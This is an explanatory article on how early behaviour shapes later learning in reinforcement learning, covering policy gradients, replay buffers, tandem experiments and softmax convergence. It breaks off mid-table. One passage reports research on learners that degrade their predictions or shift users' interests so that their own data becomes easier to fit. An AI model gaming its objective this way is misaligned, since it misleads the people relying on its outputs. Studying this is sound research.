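# How early behaviour shapes later learning in reinforcement learning

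## How a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. The agent has to discover which actions lead to reward by trying them, because no teacher supplies the correct ones. The record of what it tried becomes its training data. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, large language models.

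Most machine learning uses data that somebody collected beforehand and that don't change as the model learns. A reinforcement learning agent starts with some arbitrary or inherited behaviour, gathers experience by acting on it, adjusts, and then gathers more experience with the adjusted behaviour. A lucky success in the first few minutes can therefore affect what the agent tries for the next hour, and what it tries limits what it can learn. How much these early events determine the trained agent's behaviour is an open question, despite a fair amount of theory and experiment.

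### A corridor with two rewards

Textbooks often teach that vocabulary with a gridworld, a toy environment of squares that the agent moves through one step at a time. A simple example has nine squares in a row, numbered 1 to 9, and the agent starts on square 3. Square 1, two steps to the left, gives a reward of 1. Square 9, six steps to the right, gives a reward of 10. The other squares give no reward, and an episode (one attempt) ends when the agent reaches either end.

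The *state* is the agent's situation, here the number of its square. The *actions* are left and right. The *reward* is the number that the environment returns after each action. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, so every return in this corridor is either 1 or 10. (Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor such as 0.9 for each step of delay after the first. The direct walk to square 9 is then worth about 5.9 and the direct walk to square 1 is worth 0.9, so the far square remains the better target.)

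A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network with weights θ. A policy's *visitation distribution* is how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. An agent that always steps left visits squares 3, 2 and 1 and has no experience of the other six.

The *value function* gives the average return from a state if the agent follows a particular policy from then on, so the same state can have different values under different policies. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step will reach the large reward from square 8 seven times out of eight, which gives square 8 a value of 8.875 under that policy. Under the always-left policy, its value is 1. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

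From the starting square, the coin-tossing agent reaches square 9 before square 1 in one episode out of four, for an average return of 3.25. Always stepping right would earn 10. An agent can neglect part of its world without doing worse. Barto notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the aim is to collect as much reward as possible while behaving, which doesn't always take a policy that is optimal in every state, since the agent may never visit some of them. An agent that always steps right loses nothing by not knowing about square 2, but one that always steps left loses 9 points an episode by not knowing about square 8, and the rewards it receives give no sign of the loss.

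### The objective and its gradient

In the taxonomy of the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), methods that learn no model of the environment fall into two families. Value-based methods estimate action values and let the policy follow from them, typically by picking the action with the highest estimate. Policy optimisation methods adjust the policy's own parameters to increase the expected return, which is

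$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big].$$

Here τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its return, and the subscript means the average is over trajectories that the policy with weights θ produces.

To increase J by small steps one needs its gradient, the direction in which a change of weights raises J fastest. The derivation in OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of introductory course material, is short. The probability of a trajectory is a product: the probability of the starting state, then for each step the policy's probability of the action times the environment's probability of the next state. The gradient of any probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that one can estimate by sampling. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the starting state and the environment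 drop out because they do not contain θ. What remains is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\Big].$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely, and the return scales the step in that direction. In practice the agent plays a batch of episodes, computes the bracketed quantity for each, averages the results, and updates the weights. If one episode in the batch ended on square 9 and three ended on square 1, the gradients for the actions in the first episode are multiplied by 10 and those in the other three by 1.

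When weighting each action in the gradient, practitioners usually count only the rewards that came after it and subtract a baseline, most often an estimate of the state's value. The result estimates the action's *advantage*, which is how much better it does than the policy's average from that state. Both changes make the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

The weights θ appear in the policy-gradient formula both in the log-probability and in the subscript of the expectation, where they determine which trajectories are averaged. OpenAI warns newcomers that this differs from ordinary supervised learning, where the loss is defined on a fixed data distribution that does not depend on the parameters. Here the data must come from the most recent policy. The policy-gradient "loss" also doesn't measure performance, and an agent that keeps lowering it on one batch will usually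 get worse at the task.

The formula is exact as an average over infinitely many episodes, but an agent has only a finite batch. If the policy produces an excellent trajectory once in a million episodes, a batch of a thousand will almost always miss it, and its return, however large, will then have no effect on the update.

### Old data and other agents' data

*On-policy data* is experience gathered by the current policy, and the formula above requires it. After one update, the batch is slightly out of date because an older policy produced it. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, a second step on the same samples needs a new objective and a new estimator, and algorithms that reuse samples this way have to keep their updates small.

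*Off-policy data* is experience gathered by another policy or by an older version of the same one. Some algorithms can use it directly. The standard example is Q-learning, which after each step from state s to state s′ with reward r adjusts its estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where α is a step size and γ is the discount factor. The maximum refers to the best next action according to the current estimates, whatever the agent actually did next. SARSA, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, classes as on-policy where Q-learning is off-policy, puts the next action actually taken in place of the maximum.

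Suppose the corridor data come from a policy that steps left 95% of the time on every square, and that every square turns up often in them. Without discounting, SARSA would value square 8 at about 1.5, since that policy usually moves away from the large reward. Q-learning would value it at 10, which is what the best policy would earn from there. Off-policy learning makes the agent's conclusions depend less on its behaviour, but it can't make up for missing experience. According to the textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning*, an off-policy learner can find the optimal policy even while acting at random, but only "as long as it explores enough".

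Off-policy agents commonly keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which they draw training batches. Lecturers at Georgia Tech describe a buffer that holds individual transitions, discards the oldest as new ones arrive, and returns random samples. Consecutive steps of an episode are very similar, so random sampling makes the transitions in a batch less alike. The buffer also keeps early experience in the training data, and the network may train on it many times.

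### Devices for exploration

An agent that only repeats what has worked best so far can miss better actions, so nearly every algorithm includes some way of varying the agent's behaviour.

- *Epsilon-greedy* action selection: with a small probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest estimated value.
- An *entropy bonus*: the designer adds a term to the objective that pays the policy for keeping its action probabilities spread out.
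- A *novelty reward*: the agent receives extra reward for reaching states that it has seldom or never visited.

In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, a paper on reinforcement learning as a model of animal behaviour, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) explain why agents are given ways to explore. Agents that only exploit tend to get stuck in local optima, where no small change improves their behaviour although a very different behaviour would do better.

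These devices keep every action possible, but a long sequence of unlikely actions can still be extremely rare. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the preferred action has probability 1 − ε/2, or 0.95, a figure that Kang also uses in lecture slides about a similar corridor. If the preferred action is left on every square, an agent starting on square 3 reaches square 9 before square 1 about once in 47 million episodes. Each step has a one-in-twenty chance of going right, but the agent needs at least six steps to the right to reach the far reward, and it starts only two squares from the left end, where the episode ends.

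### The same loop in language models

Developers of large language models now run this procedure on text. The prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or a piece of one) is an action, and the finished answer is the trajectory. The policy is the language model, which has already learned from a vast body of text before reinforcement learning begins. The model samples one or more answers to each prompt, often several, and a scorer gives each answer a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Where a program can check the answer, as with a sum that has a known result or code that must pass tests, the check supplies the reward. The update then raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method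 needs a strong starting point to work. One reason is that a policy gradient update can only strengthen answers that the model has produced.

### Path dependence, and two routes to it

The worry about early events is generally called *path dependence*. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, define it as "the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of the training process" and its dynamics. When path dependence is high, what a network learns early varies from run to run and largely determines how it turns out. When it is low, runs converge on much the same result regardless of the order in which they learn its parts. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about where real systems fall between these extremes. They suggest measuring how well a half-trained model predicts the final one and how well one run predicts another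 with slightly different settings, and these two measurements may or may not be correlated.

Two comments beneath the post help narrow the definition of path dependence. One commenter described a small network on toy data that trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on its weights and then without it. The effect of those 100 steps lasted for at least 5,000 more. Another commenter accepted that a deliberate nudge can send training to a different end state but wouldn't call this path dependence, because ordinary runs might all reach the same end state anyway. Both readings matter for reinforcement learning, because either a designer or chance can nudge training. Chance acts through the *seed*, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial weights and sampled actions.

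Robert Kirk, also commenting, thought the answer would differ between training processes, and gave reinforcement learning as an example where different seeds often give quite different results. Another commenter predicted that most of the safety-relevant path dependence in future systems would come from models' behaviour influencing their own training data. This happens by default in reinforcement learning, but not in the usual next-word training of language models.

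Early training can also do its damage inside the network, and the corridor shows how the two cases differ.

A policy-gradient agent that starts out stepping left or right with equal probability has a 24% chance of ending all of its first five episodes on square 1. If it does, every return in the batch is 1, and a plain update makes the steps that led there more likely. Suppose a few such updates lower the probability of stepping right from 0.5 to 0.1 on every square. The chance of reaching square 9 in an episode then falls from one in four to about one in 540,000. The network would still learn from episodes ending on square 9 if someone added a few to its training data. In this *data route*, early behaviour limits later learning because the agent never gathers the informative experience.

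Suppose a value-based agent with a replay buffer also ends its first episodes on square 1. Its network trains on them hundreds of times, until it outputs something close to 1 for every square and every action. Random exploration later takes the agent to square 9 more than once, and the buffer stores those episodes. But by then many of the network's internal units output zero whatever the input, so training on those episodes hardly changes its estimates, and the agent keeps turning left. In this *network route*, early training limits later learning because the network can no longer make good use of new experience. Primacy bias, an overfitting to early experience that damages later learning, is an example.

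Both agents go on collecting 1 per episode, so a plot of returns would not distinguish them, but two interventions would. The first is to give the stuck agent the experience it lacks and see whether it recovers. The second is to train a freshly initialised network on the stuck agent's buffer and see whether that network finds the way to square 9. Tandem experiments, in which a second network learns from the data that a first one gathers, are similar to this second test. A real agent may well fail both ways at once, because a network that has stopped learning also stops changing its behaviour, and the buffer then fills with more episodes that end on square 1.

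## Learning from a fixed dataset and learning from one's own behaviour

A program that learns to label photographs adjusts its weights θ to minimise the average loss over a fixed collection,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where z is an example, ℓ(z; θ) measures the network's error on it, and D is the distribution that the examples come from. The weights don't appear in D. If the network is hopeless at owls after an hour, the next hour's batches still contain as many owls as before, and each full pass through the collection presents every owl again. The order of the examples can matter, because what a network learns first may affect how it fits the rest, but nothing drops out of the collection on account of the network's mistakes.

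A reinforcement learning agent's data distribution, D(θ), depends on its parameters θ. An agent in the corridor with a low estimate of square 8's value rarely goes there, so its next batch contains few of the visits that would raise the estimate. Unlike the photograph labeller, the agent can also lower its loss by acting in ways that make its data easier to fit.

### Shifts that a learner causes

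Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. If a crash predictor is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, its inputs shift, but the predictor didn't cause the change. A collision alarm that works well does cause a shift, because drivers brake when they hear it and avoid the predicted crashes. Krueger and colleagues don't regard such shifts as bad in themselves. In reinforcement learning, designers usually want them, because an agent gets more reward by moving to better states.

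A learner's effects on its own data are less welcome when the designer only wanted good predictions. A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks could improve its score by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. Whether a learner exploits such an opportunity depends on the training algorithm as well as the score. Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments, which they call unit tests, to check for this behaviour.

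In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But predicting above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness of the other at the next step, which lowers the later loss. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test, keeping their predictions near 0. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed the test by making less accurate predictions that made later data easier to predict, even though the loss function had not changed.

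The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The agent's discount factor is zero, so it should ignore the next reward and defect. A plain policy-gradient agent defected. A Q-learning agent with ε = 0.1 kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without population-based training.

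The agent's own data caused this. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would learn to defect. But an epsilon-greedy agent mostly repeats itself, so its experience consists largely of cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. The estimates for the two actions can then be about equal. Which habit a run ended with depended on the random seed, even though the environment had only two actions and was easy to explore.

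Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier moves. This reduced failures in both unit tests to near the baseline in most settings. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy faster and also changed the users' interests faster and further.

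### Predictions that alter their own targets

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed the same feedback for predictors that somebody deploys and later retrains. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that judges an applicant risky charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. The central object in their framework is the map D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with weights θ. Retraining on the latest data is then the rule

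$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this rule returns the same model, so no other model fits the data it brings about any better. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is scored on the data it brings about.

Their example of a biased coin shows the difference. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so a more extreme prediction makes the coin itself more extreme. With μ = ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, converging to 0.25. Retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.4, 0.28 and 0.256, converging to the same value. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining gap, so the starting point soon stops mattering. But the optimal model has θ = 1/3. Retraining doesn't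 converge to it because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how a more extreme prediction would make the coin easier to predict.

Retraining converges to the same stable model from any start if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped) and εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε bounds how far the data move when the weights move by one unit, β bounds how sharply the gradient of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature of the loss, which is above zero when the loss is strongly convex. The losses of deep networks aren't convex in their weights, so the theorem doesn't cover most of the agents discussed here, but it does identify weak feedback from the model to its data as a condition under which early accidents don't affect the final model.

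Strong or abrupt feedback can prevent retraining from settling. Suppose a model predicts a single number θ, and the outcome is 1 if θ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. Repeatedly retraining the model on the latest data makes its prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Such abrupt responses occur in practice; for example, schools often help every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff.

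Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that a learner can avoid the problem by mixing models. Their result concerns *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Picking at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced gives an approximately stable mixture, and the approximation error shrinks as training goes on. The theorem makes no assumption about how the data respond. In the example with the alternating outcomes, a learner that trains on all its past data produces 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and gradually approaches ½.

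Farina and Perdomo see this as explaining why common methods such as gradient descent prevent runaway feedback. This is limited reassurance, because stability only compares models on the data that the deployed models produced. For example, a value estimate that predicts a return of 1 from every episode in the corridor is stable if the agent always steps left.

### Applicants whom the lender refuses

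A bank that charges a high interest rate changes its customers' chances of repaying. A lender can also distort its data without changing those chances, because it never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, and it resembles the situation of an agent that learns only about the actions it takes.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated a new bank using real distributions of FICO scores, the standard American credit rating. The bank profits if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It begins by lending only to people above some score, fits a model of repayment to the results, and from then on lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. For each of a range of starting thresholds between 500 and 800, the simulation drew 10,000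 scores, and it then tested the final rules on a million simulated applicants. Starting thresholds of 650 or more led to essentially useless rules however much data the bank collected, while lower ones could lead to nearly optimal rules.

Lowering the first threshold helps but doesn't remove the difficulty. Kilbertus and colleagues considered learners that never accept a kind of applicant they previously refused. Many standard classifiers behave this way when their training data contain no errors, since they change their rule only in response to mistakes. If the bank starts out too strict and everyone it lends to repays, its records contain no mistakes, so such a learner will never reach the best rule.

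Their remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of a loan, then weight each observed outcome by one over the probability of granting that loan. A rare loan to a low-scoring applicant then also represents the similar applicants whom the bank refused. With unlimited data, this is enough to find the best rule. With limited data, tiny probabilities produce enormous weights, which make the estimates very noisy. The epsilon-greedy agent in the corridor also gives every path some chance, but it would take a very long time to benefit.

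Excessive leniency is easier to correct than excessive strictness, because a bank that lends to risky borrowers sees them default, and its next training set includes those defaults.

### Acting on an overestimate

The generous bank is an example of what Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call *corrective feedback*. They explain it with a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives its reward at once. Suppose the agent's estimate for an action is 5 and the true reward is 1. If 5 is the highest estimate, the agent takes the action, receives 1, and lowers the estimate. The agent tests any action whose overestimate ranks it first, so it collects the data it needs to correct its current errors. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot collect new data, so its overestimate of an action that the dataset seldom includes can persist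 indefinitely.

An agent's influence over its own data has a benefit as well as dangers, because the agent tries the actions it overestimates and can then correct those estimates. It avoids the actions it underestimates, so only exploration will supply the evidence needed to correct them.

### The tandem experiments

In ordinary training, a deep reinforcement learning agent's learning and its data change together, so it is hard to tell how much the agent depends on correcting its own overestimates. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) separated the learning from the data with a design from psychology. In 1963, Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual experience but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control acquired adequate vision.

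In the software version, an *active* agent plays a game and learns from its replay buffer. A *passive* agent with the same architecture but different random initial weights trains on the same batches in the same order, but never chooses an action that enters the data. The agents were Double DQNs, a form of Q-learning with a deep network, and the researchers tested them mainly on 57 Atari games. Training lasted 200 million steps per game, and after every million steps each agent played separately to measure its score.

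The passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from experience that had been sufficient for their active partners. The two networks tended to assign similar values to the action the active agent would take, but their values for the other actions differed much more. After 100 million steps, their preferred actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. That figure probably exaggerates the difference in play, because in many states of a game like Pong the choice of action has no lasting effect, but the scores also diverged. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network also strongly overestimated some action values, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

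Two networks trained on the same data from different initial weights learned different policies, and only the policy that had produced the data worked well. Ostrovski and colleagues examined three possible causes of this gap.

*Bootstrapping* means training an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate, as Q-learning does with the value of the next state. Errors can compound this way, so the researchers gave the passive network the active network's targets, and both trained on identical inputs and targets. The overestimation vanished, but the gap in scores shrank only a little. The passive agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games, so bootstrapping amplified the problem but was not its main cause.

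The *data distribution* had a much larger effect. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent did better relative to it, since the batches included more of the actions the active agent rated as inferior. Randomness in the game itself, which adds no new choices of action, made no substantial difference. Enlarging the passive agent's replay buffer beyond the usual million transitions mostly delayed its decline. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that dataset size explains why other researchers successfully trained agents on fixed Atari data, because those datasets held all 200 million transitions from a training run.

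In the most severe test, the *forked* tandem, the researchers trained one agent normally for a while, then copied its weights into a passive agent. The original kept playing with its policy frozen, and the copy trained on the data from that play. The copy started out as good as the original and learned from data generated by its own starting policy, yet its score fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. When the researchers froze the replay buffer instead of the policy, the score collapsed more slowly, probably because a buffer holds data from many successive policies and covers a wider range of behaviour.

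Replacing Q-learning with SARSA didn't prevent the collapse, and neither did regression on the returns that the frozen policy had earned, which involves no bootstrapping. The regression's error on the data fell, but play based on its estimates still collapsed, because the estimates for rarely taken actions were wrong and some were too high. A freshly initialised network in the same test also learned to predict the returns but never played better than chance, so the inherited weights didn't cause the collapse.

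That leaves *function approximation*, using a network that generalises from actions that are common in its data to actions that are scarce there. Changing the optimiser didn't change the gap, and giving the passive network extra updates widened it, so undertraining doesn't explain it. In small control tasks, the gap was narrower with wider networks and wider with deeper ones. The passive agent matched the active agent when it shared all of the active agent's layers except the last and trained only its own last layer. Training the passive network to copy all of the active network's outputs, including the values for actions the active agent didn't take, also closed most of the gap.

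Ostrovski and colleagues then let the passive agent train partly on its own experience. The gap shrank substantially when that experience made up 10 to 20% of each batch and disappeared when it made up half. They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data. This conjecture goes beyond their experiments, which used value-based agents, mostly on Atari, but the forked results are hard to explain without some instability of this kind.

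The tandem effect also weakens the test of training a fresh network on a stuck agent's buffer. Success would still indicate that the problem was in the old network, but failure is much weaker evidence that the problem was in the data, because fresh networks often fail even on the buffers of agents that succeeded.

### Later comparisons of online and offline learning

Later work has found the same dependence in other kinds of agent. *Ensemble* methods train several agents together and pool their experience, hoping that their differences will improve exploration. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) reports that the individual members do clearly worse than a single agent trained alone. Each member generates only a small part of the pooled data and learns inefficiently from the rest. The wider exploration may still have a benefit that this loss hides.

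Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the comparison with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on trajectories that the model generates. Across 31 tasks in robotics and simple games, passive agents commonly did worse than active ones, even though such a model might be expected to suffer less from another agent's data, since the way a robot's leg moves doesn't depend on who is controlling it. Some passive agents received the active agent's batches in the original order, while others could sample from its complete buffer from the start.

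In a small maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The cells along its final path had a median of 650 visits in the buffer, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent with the complete buffer and 37 for the one with the original order. A policy that trains inside an imperfect model learns to exploit the model's errors. An active agent then goes where the model predicted a high reward, and the data it collects there correct the model. A passive policy drifts into places where the model is wrong and receives no correction. Classifiers that start from different random weights and train on the same data usually perform about equally well. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference from reinforcement learning to the fact that a policy determines the inputs on which it will have to perform.

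Passive agents recovered if they could collect about 10% additional data themselves. A version that collected data only when its model's errors on its own trajectories became unusually large needed 5.67% additional data on average. In a few tasks, such as a simplified Space Invaders, passive agents needed no additional data.

Early behaviour was useful in these experiments, even when it was poor. Chen and colleagues treated the second half of an active agent's buffer as expert data, and passive agents trained on that half alone did worse than those trained on the whole buffer. An expert's trajectories cover few states off the route to the goal, so a learner that strays from the route reaches states its model was not trained on. Data gathered with a novelty bonus also helped passive agents. On two hard tasks, however, data from pure exploration were much worse than data from pursuing the task,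 and on one of these a mixture of the two worked best.

### When acting on a mistake doesn't repair it

The correction in the bandit works because the reward arrives immediately and is accurate. In longer tasks, a Q-learning agent relies on bootstrapped targets. Kumar and colleagues showed that, with these targets, visiting a state doesn't necessarily improve the estimate there and can make it worse.

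Their example is a tree with seven states. The agent starts at the root, goes left or right twice, and collects a reward at one of four leaves. Every episode passes through the root, while a leaf gets on average a quarter as many visits. But the estimates at the root depend on those at the middle states, which depend on the leaves. The root therefore receives most of its updates while its targets are still wrong. With a table of separate values for each state, the errors would eventually disappear. A network shares its weights among states, so an update towards a wrong target at the root can also make a correct estimate elsewhere wrong.

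Kumar and colleagues proved that this can be extremely slow. For a family of problems with 2ᴴ states, Q-learning on on-policy data or a replay buffer either never converges or needs a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as γ⁻ᴴ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, adding ten to H almost triples that bound. The result holds even when the learner's features can represent the correct values almost perfectly and every transition is available.

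Their experiments on small problems also gave the algorithm every possible transition and varied only how heavily each one counted. When the weights matched how often the current policy visited each transition, learning could settle on values far from the correct ones and never recover. Weights that matched a replay buffer caused this less often but made training unstable, sometimes just after the policy had become nearly optimal. The failure doesn't fit neatly into either the data route or the network route, because the informative transitions were present and the network could represent the answer, but the agent's own behaviour gave those transitions too little weight.

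*DisCor* addresses this problem by giving more weight to transitions whose targets are probably accurate, so the agent learns the leaves of the tree before the root. On a benchmark of ten robotic tasks and on several other manipulation problems, Kumar and colleagues report final success rates 50% higher than those of soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm.

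## How policy-gradient updates strengthen what is sampled first

Policy-gradient agents have a simpler form of the weighting problem that Kumar and colleagues found in Q-learning, because the gradient for an action contains the probability of taking that action.

This is easiest to see in a plain bandit, which has only one state, so the agent simply picks one of several actions (usually called arms) again and again. A *softmax* policy stores one number per arm, its logit θ(a), and pulls arm a with probability

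$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}.$$

Suppose the agent pulls arm a and receives r(a). With step size η, the policy gradient raises that arm's logit by η r(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the logit of every other arm b by η r(a)π(b). If all rewards are positive, every pull makes the pulled arm more likely, even if it is the worst one. The worst arm becomes less likely only when the agent pulls a better arm, whose higher reward makes the update larger.

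Averaging over the agent's random choice of arm gives the expected change in a logit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta(a)] = \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big),$$

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The bracket is the arm's advantage. The factor π(a) is there because the agent learns about an arm mostly by pulling it, so an excellent arm with a probability of 1% gets only a hundredth of the push that its advantage would otherwise earn.

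### Exact gradients

Theorists often study only the averaged update, which removes the randomness of sampling. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that a softmax policy trained with this update on a bandit always converges to the best arm. After t updates, its average reward is at most 5/(c²t) below the best arm's, where c is the lowest probability that the best arm has at any point in the run. If the policy starts with K equally likely arms, c is 1/K. Otherwise c depends on the starting policy and can be very small.

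One example has three arms that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Two runs both began with a 94% probability on the worst arm. The good start put 5% on the best arm and 1% on the second-best, and the bad start swapped those two probabilities. From the good start, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. From the bad start, it moved towards the second-best arm and took more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

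The formula above explains the difference. From the good start, the first update raises the best arm's logit 5.7 times as much as the second arm's. From the bad start, it raises the second arm's logit 4.4 times as much as the best arm's. The best arm still has the larger advantage, but the agent pulls the second arm five times as often.

In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) call what happens next self-trapping. Suppose the best, second and worst arms now have probabilities of 2%, 80% and 18%. The worst arm lowers the average reward to 0.758, well below the second arm's 0.9. The second arm's logit therefore rises 23 times as fast as the best arm's, and the best arm's probability falls. Once the worst arm's probability is close to zero, the second arm's advantage disappears and the best arm can recover, but slowly, because its own probability is by then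 very low.

The theorem therefore guarantees that the policy converges to the optimum, but not that it does so quickly. For the bad start, c is at most 0.01, so the bound is at least 50,000/t. Because all the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative for the first 50,000 updates. If both runs were stopped after 5,000 updates, their policies would prefer different arms, which is consistent with the theorem.

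The guarantee extends to tasks with many states, under further assumptions. The gradient for an action in state s depends on how often the agent visits s as well as on the action's probability, so the proof assumes that training episodes start in every state with some positive probability. It also assumes that the policy has separate logits for each state. Episodes in the corridor always start on square 3, so the proof doesn't cover them. If some episodes started on square 8, the agent would learn about the large reward quickly, because the reward would be one step away.

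Even with a helpful choice of starting states, the wait can be absurd. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task with at most three actions per state, in which episodes start uniformly across the states and the initial policy is uniform too. With exact gradients, the number of updates needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at least

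$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}},$$

where |S| is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter.

The task is a chain in which learning the right action in one state depends on having learned it in earlier ones. Until then, the policy learns the wrong action in later states and has to unlearn it. Li and colleagues showed that the number of updates each main state takes is at least roughly the number taken by the main state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one main state took 10,000 updates, those two, four and six places later would take at least about a million, a billion and 30 trillion. Li and colleagues designed the task to be hard, so the result doesn't show that ordinary tasks behave this way, but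 it does show that a uniform start and perfect gradients don't always prevent such slow learning.

One way to shorten the wait is to add an entropy bonus, which keeps every arm's probability above a fixed positive level. Mei and colleagues proved in the 2020 paper that convergence is then exponentially fast. But the bonus also changes the policy that the updates converge to. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the policy for the three arms above would settle at about 73% on the best arm and 27% on the second. Turning the bonus off later removes this bias, but the designer has to know when to do it.

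Mei and Osband instead reduce the weight of actions with negative advantage, especially the rarest, so that these actions no longer inflate the advantage of a mediocre action that the policy already favours. From the same bad start, their method escaped much faster than the plain gradient. Their proof applies only when each state has separate logits, and they give a counterexample in which states share parameters. In an experiment where a shared network labelled handwritten digits, their method still recovered from bad starts faster than the plain gradient.

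*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) analyses a model trained on its own samples, weighted by their rewards. In softmax bandits, this training also converges to the best arm, on two distinct time scales. Data from a different policy speeds up convergence under certain conditions.

### One lucky arm

With sampled gradients, chance can have the same effect as the bad start above, and for some update rules that effect is permanent. The important example is the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the gradient to cancel the factor π(a). With exact gradients, it adds ηr(a) to the logit of every arm at every update. An arm's probability then does not affect how fast its logit changes, and convergence is exponentially fast. The widely used algorithms trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) derive from it.

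An agent that pulls one arm at a time sees only that arm's reward, so the sampled update adds ηr(a)/π(a) to the pulled arm's logit and leaves the others unchanged. The average change is still ηr(a) for every arm.

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms with rewards of 1 and 0.8, starting at 50/50 with a step size of 1. With exact gradients, the better arm's logit rises by 0.2 relative to the other's at each update, and after 50 updates its probability is above 99.99%. If the agent instead learns from sampled pulls and happens to pull the worse arm first, that arm's logit rises by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which takes its probability from 0.5 to 0.832. A second pull of the same arm adds 0.8/0.832 = 0.96 to the logit and brings the probability to 0.928. A third adds 0.86 and brings it to 0.968.

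The chance that the agent has never tried the better arm is the product of these probabilities. The table also gives the figures for the plain policy gradient with the same arms, start and step size.

| Pull | Natural: chance of the worse arm | Natural: better arm still untried | Plain: chance of the worse arm | Plain: better arm still untried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
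| 2 | 0.832 | 0.416 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
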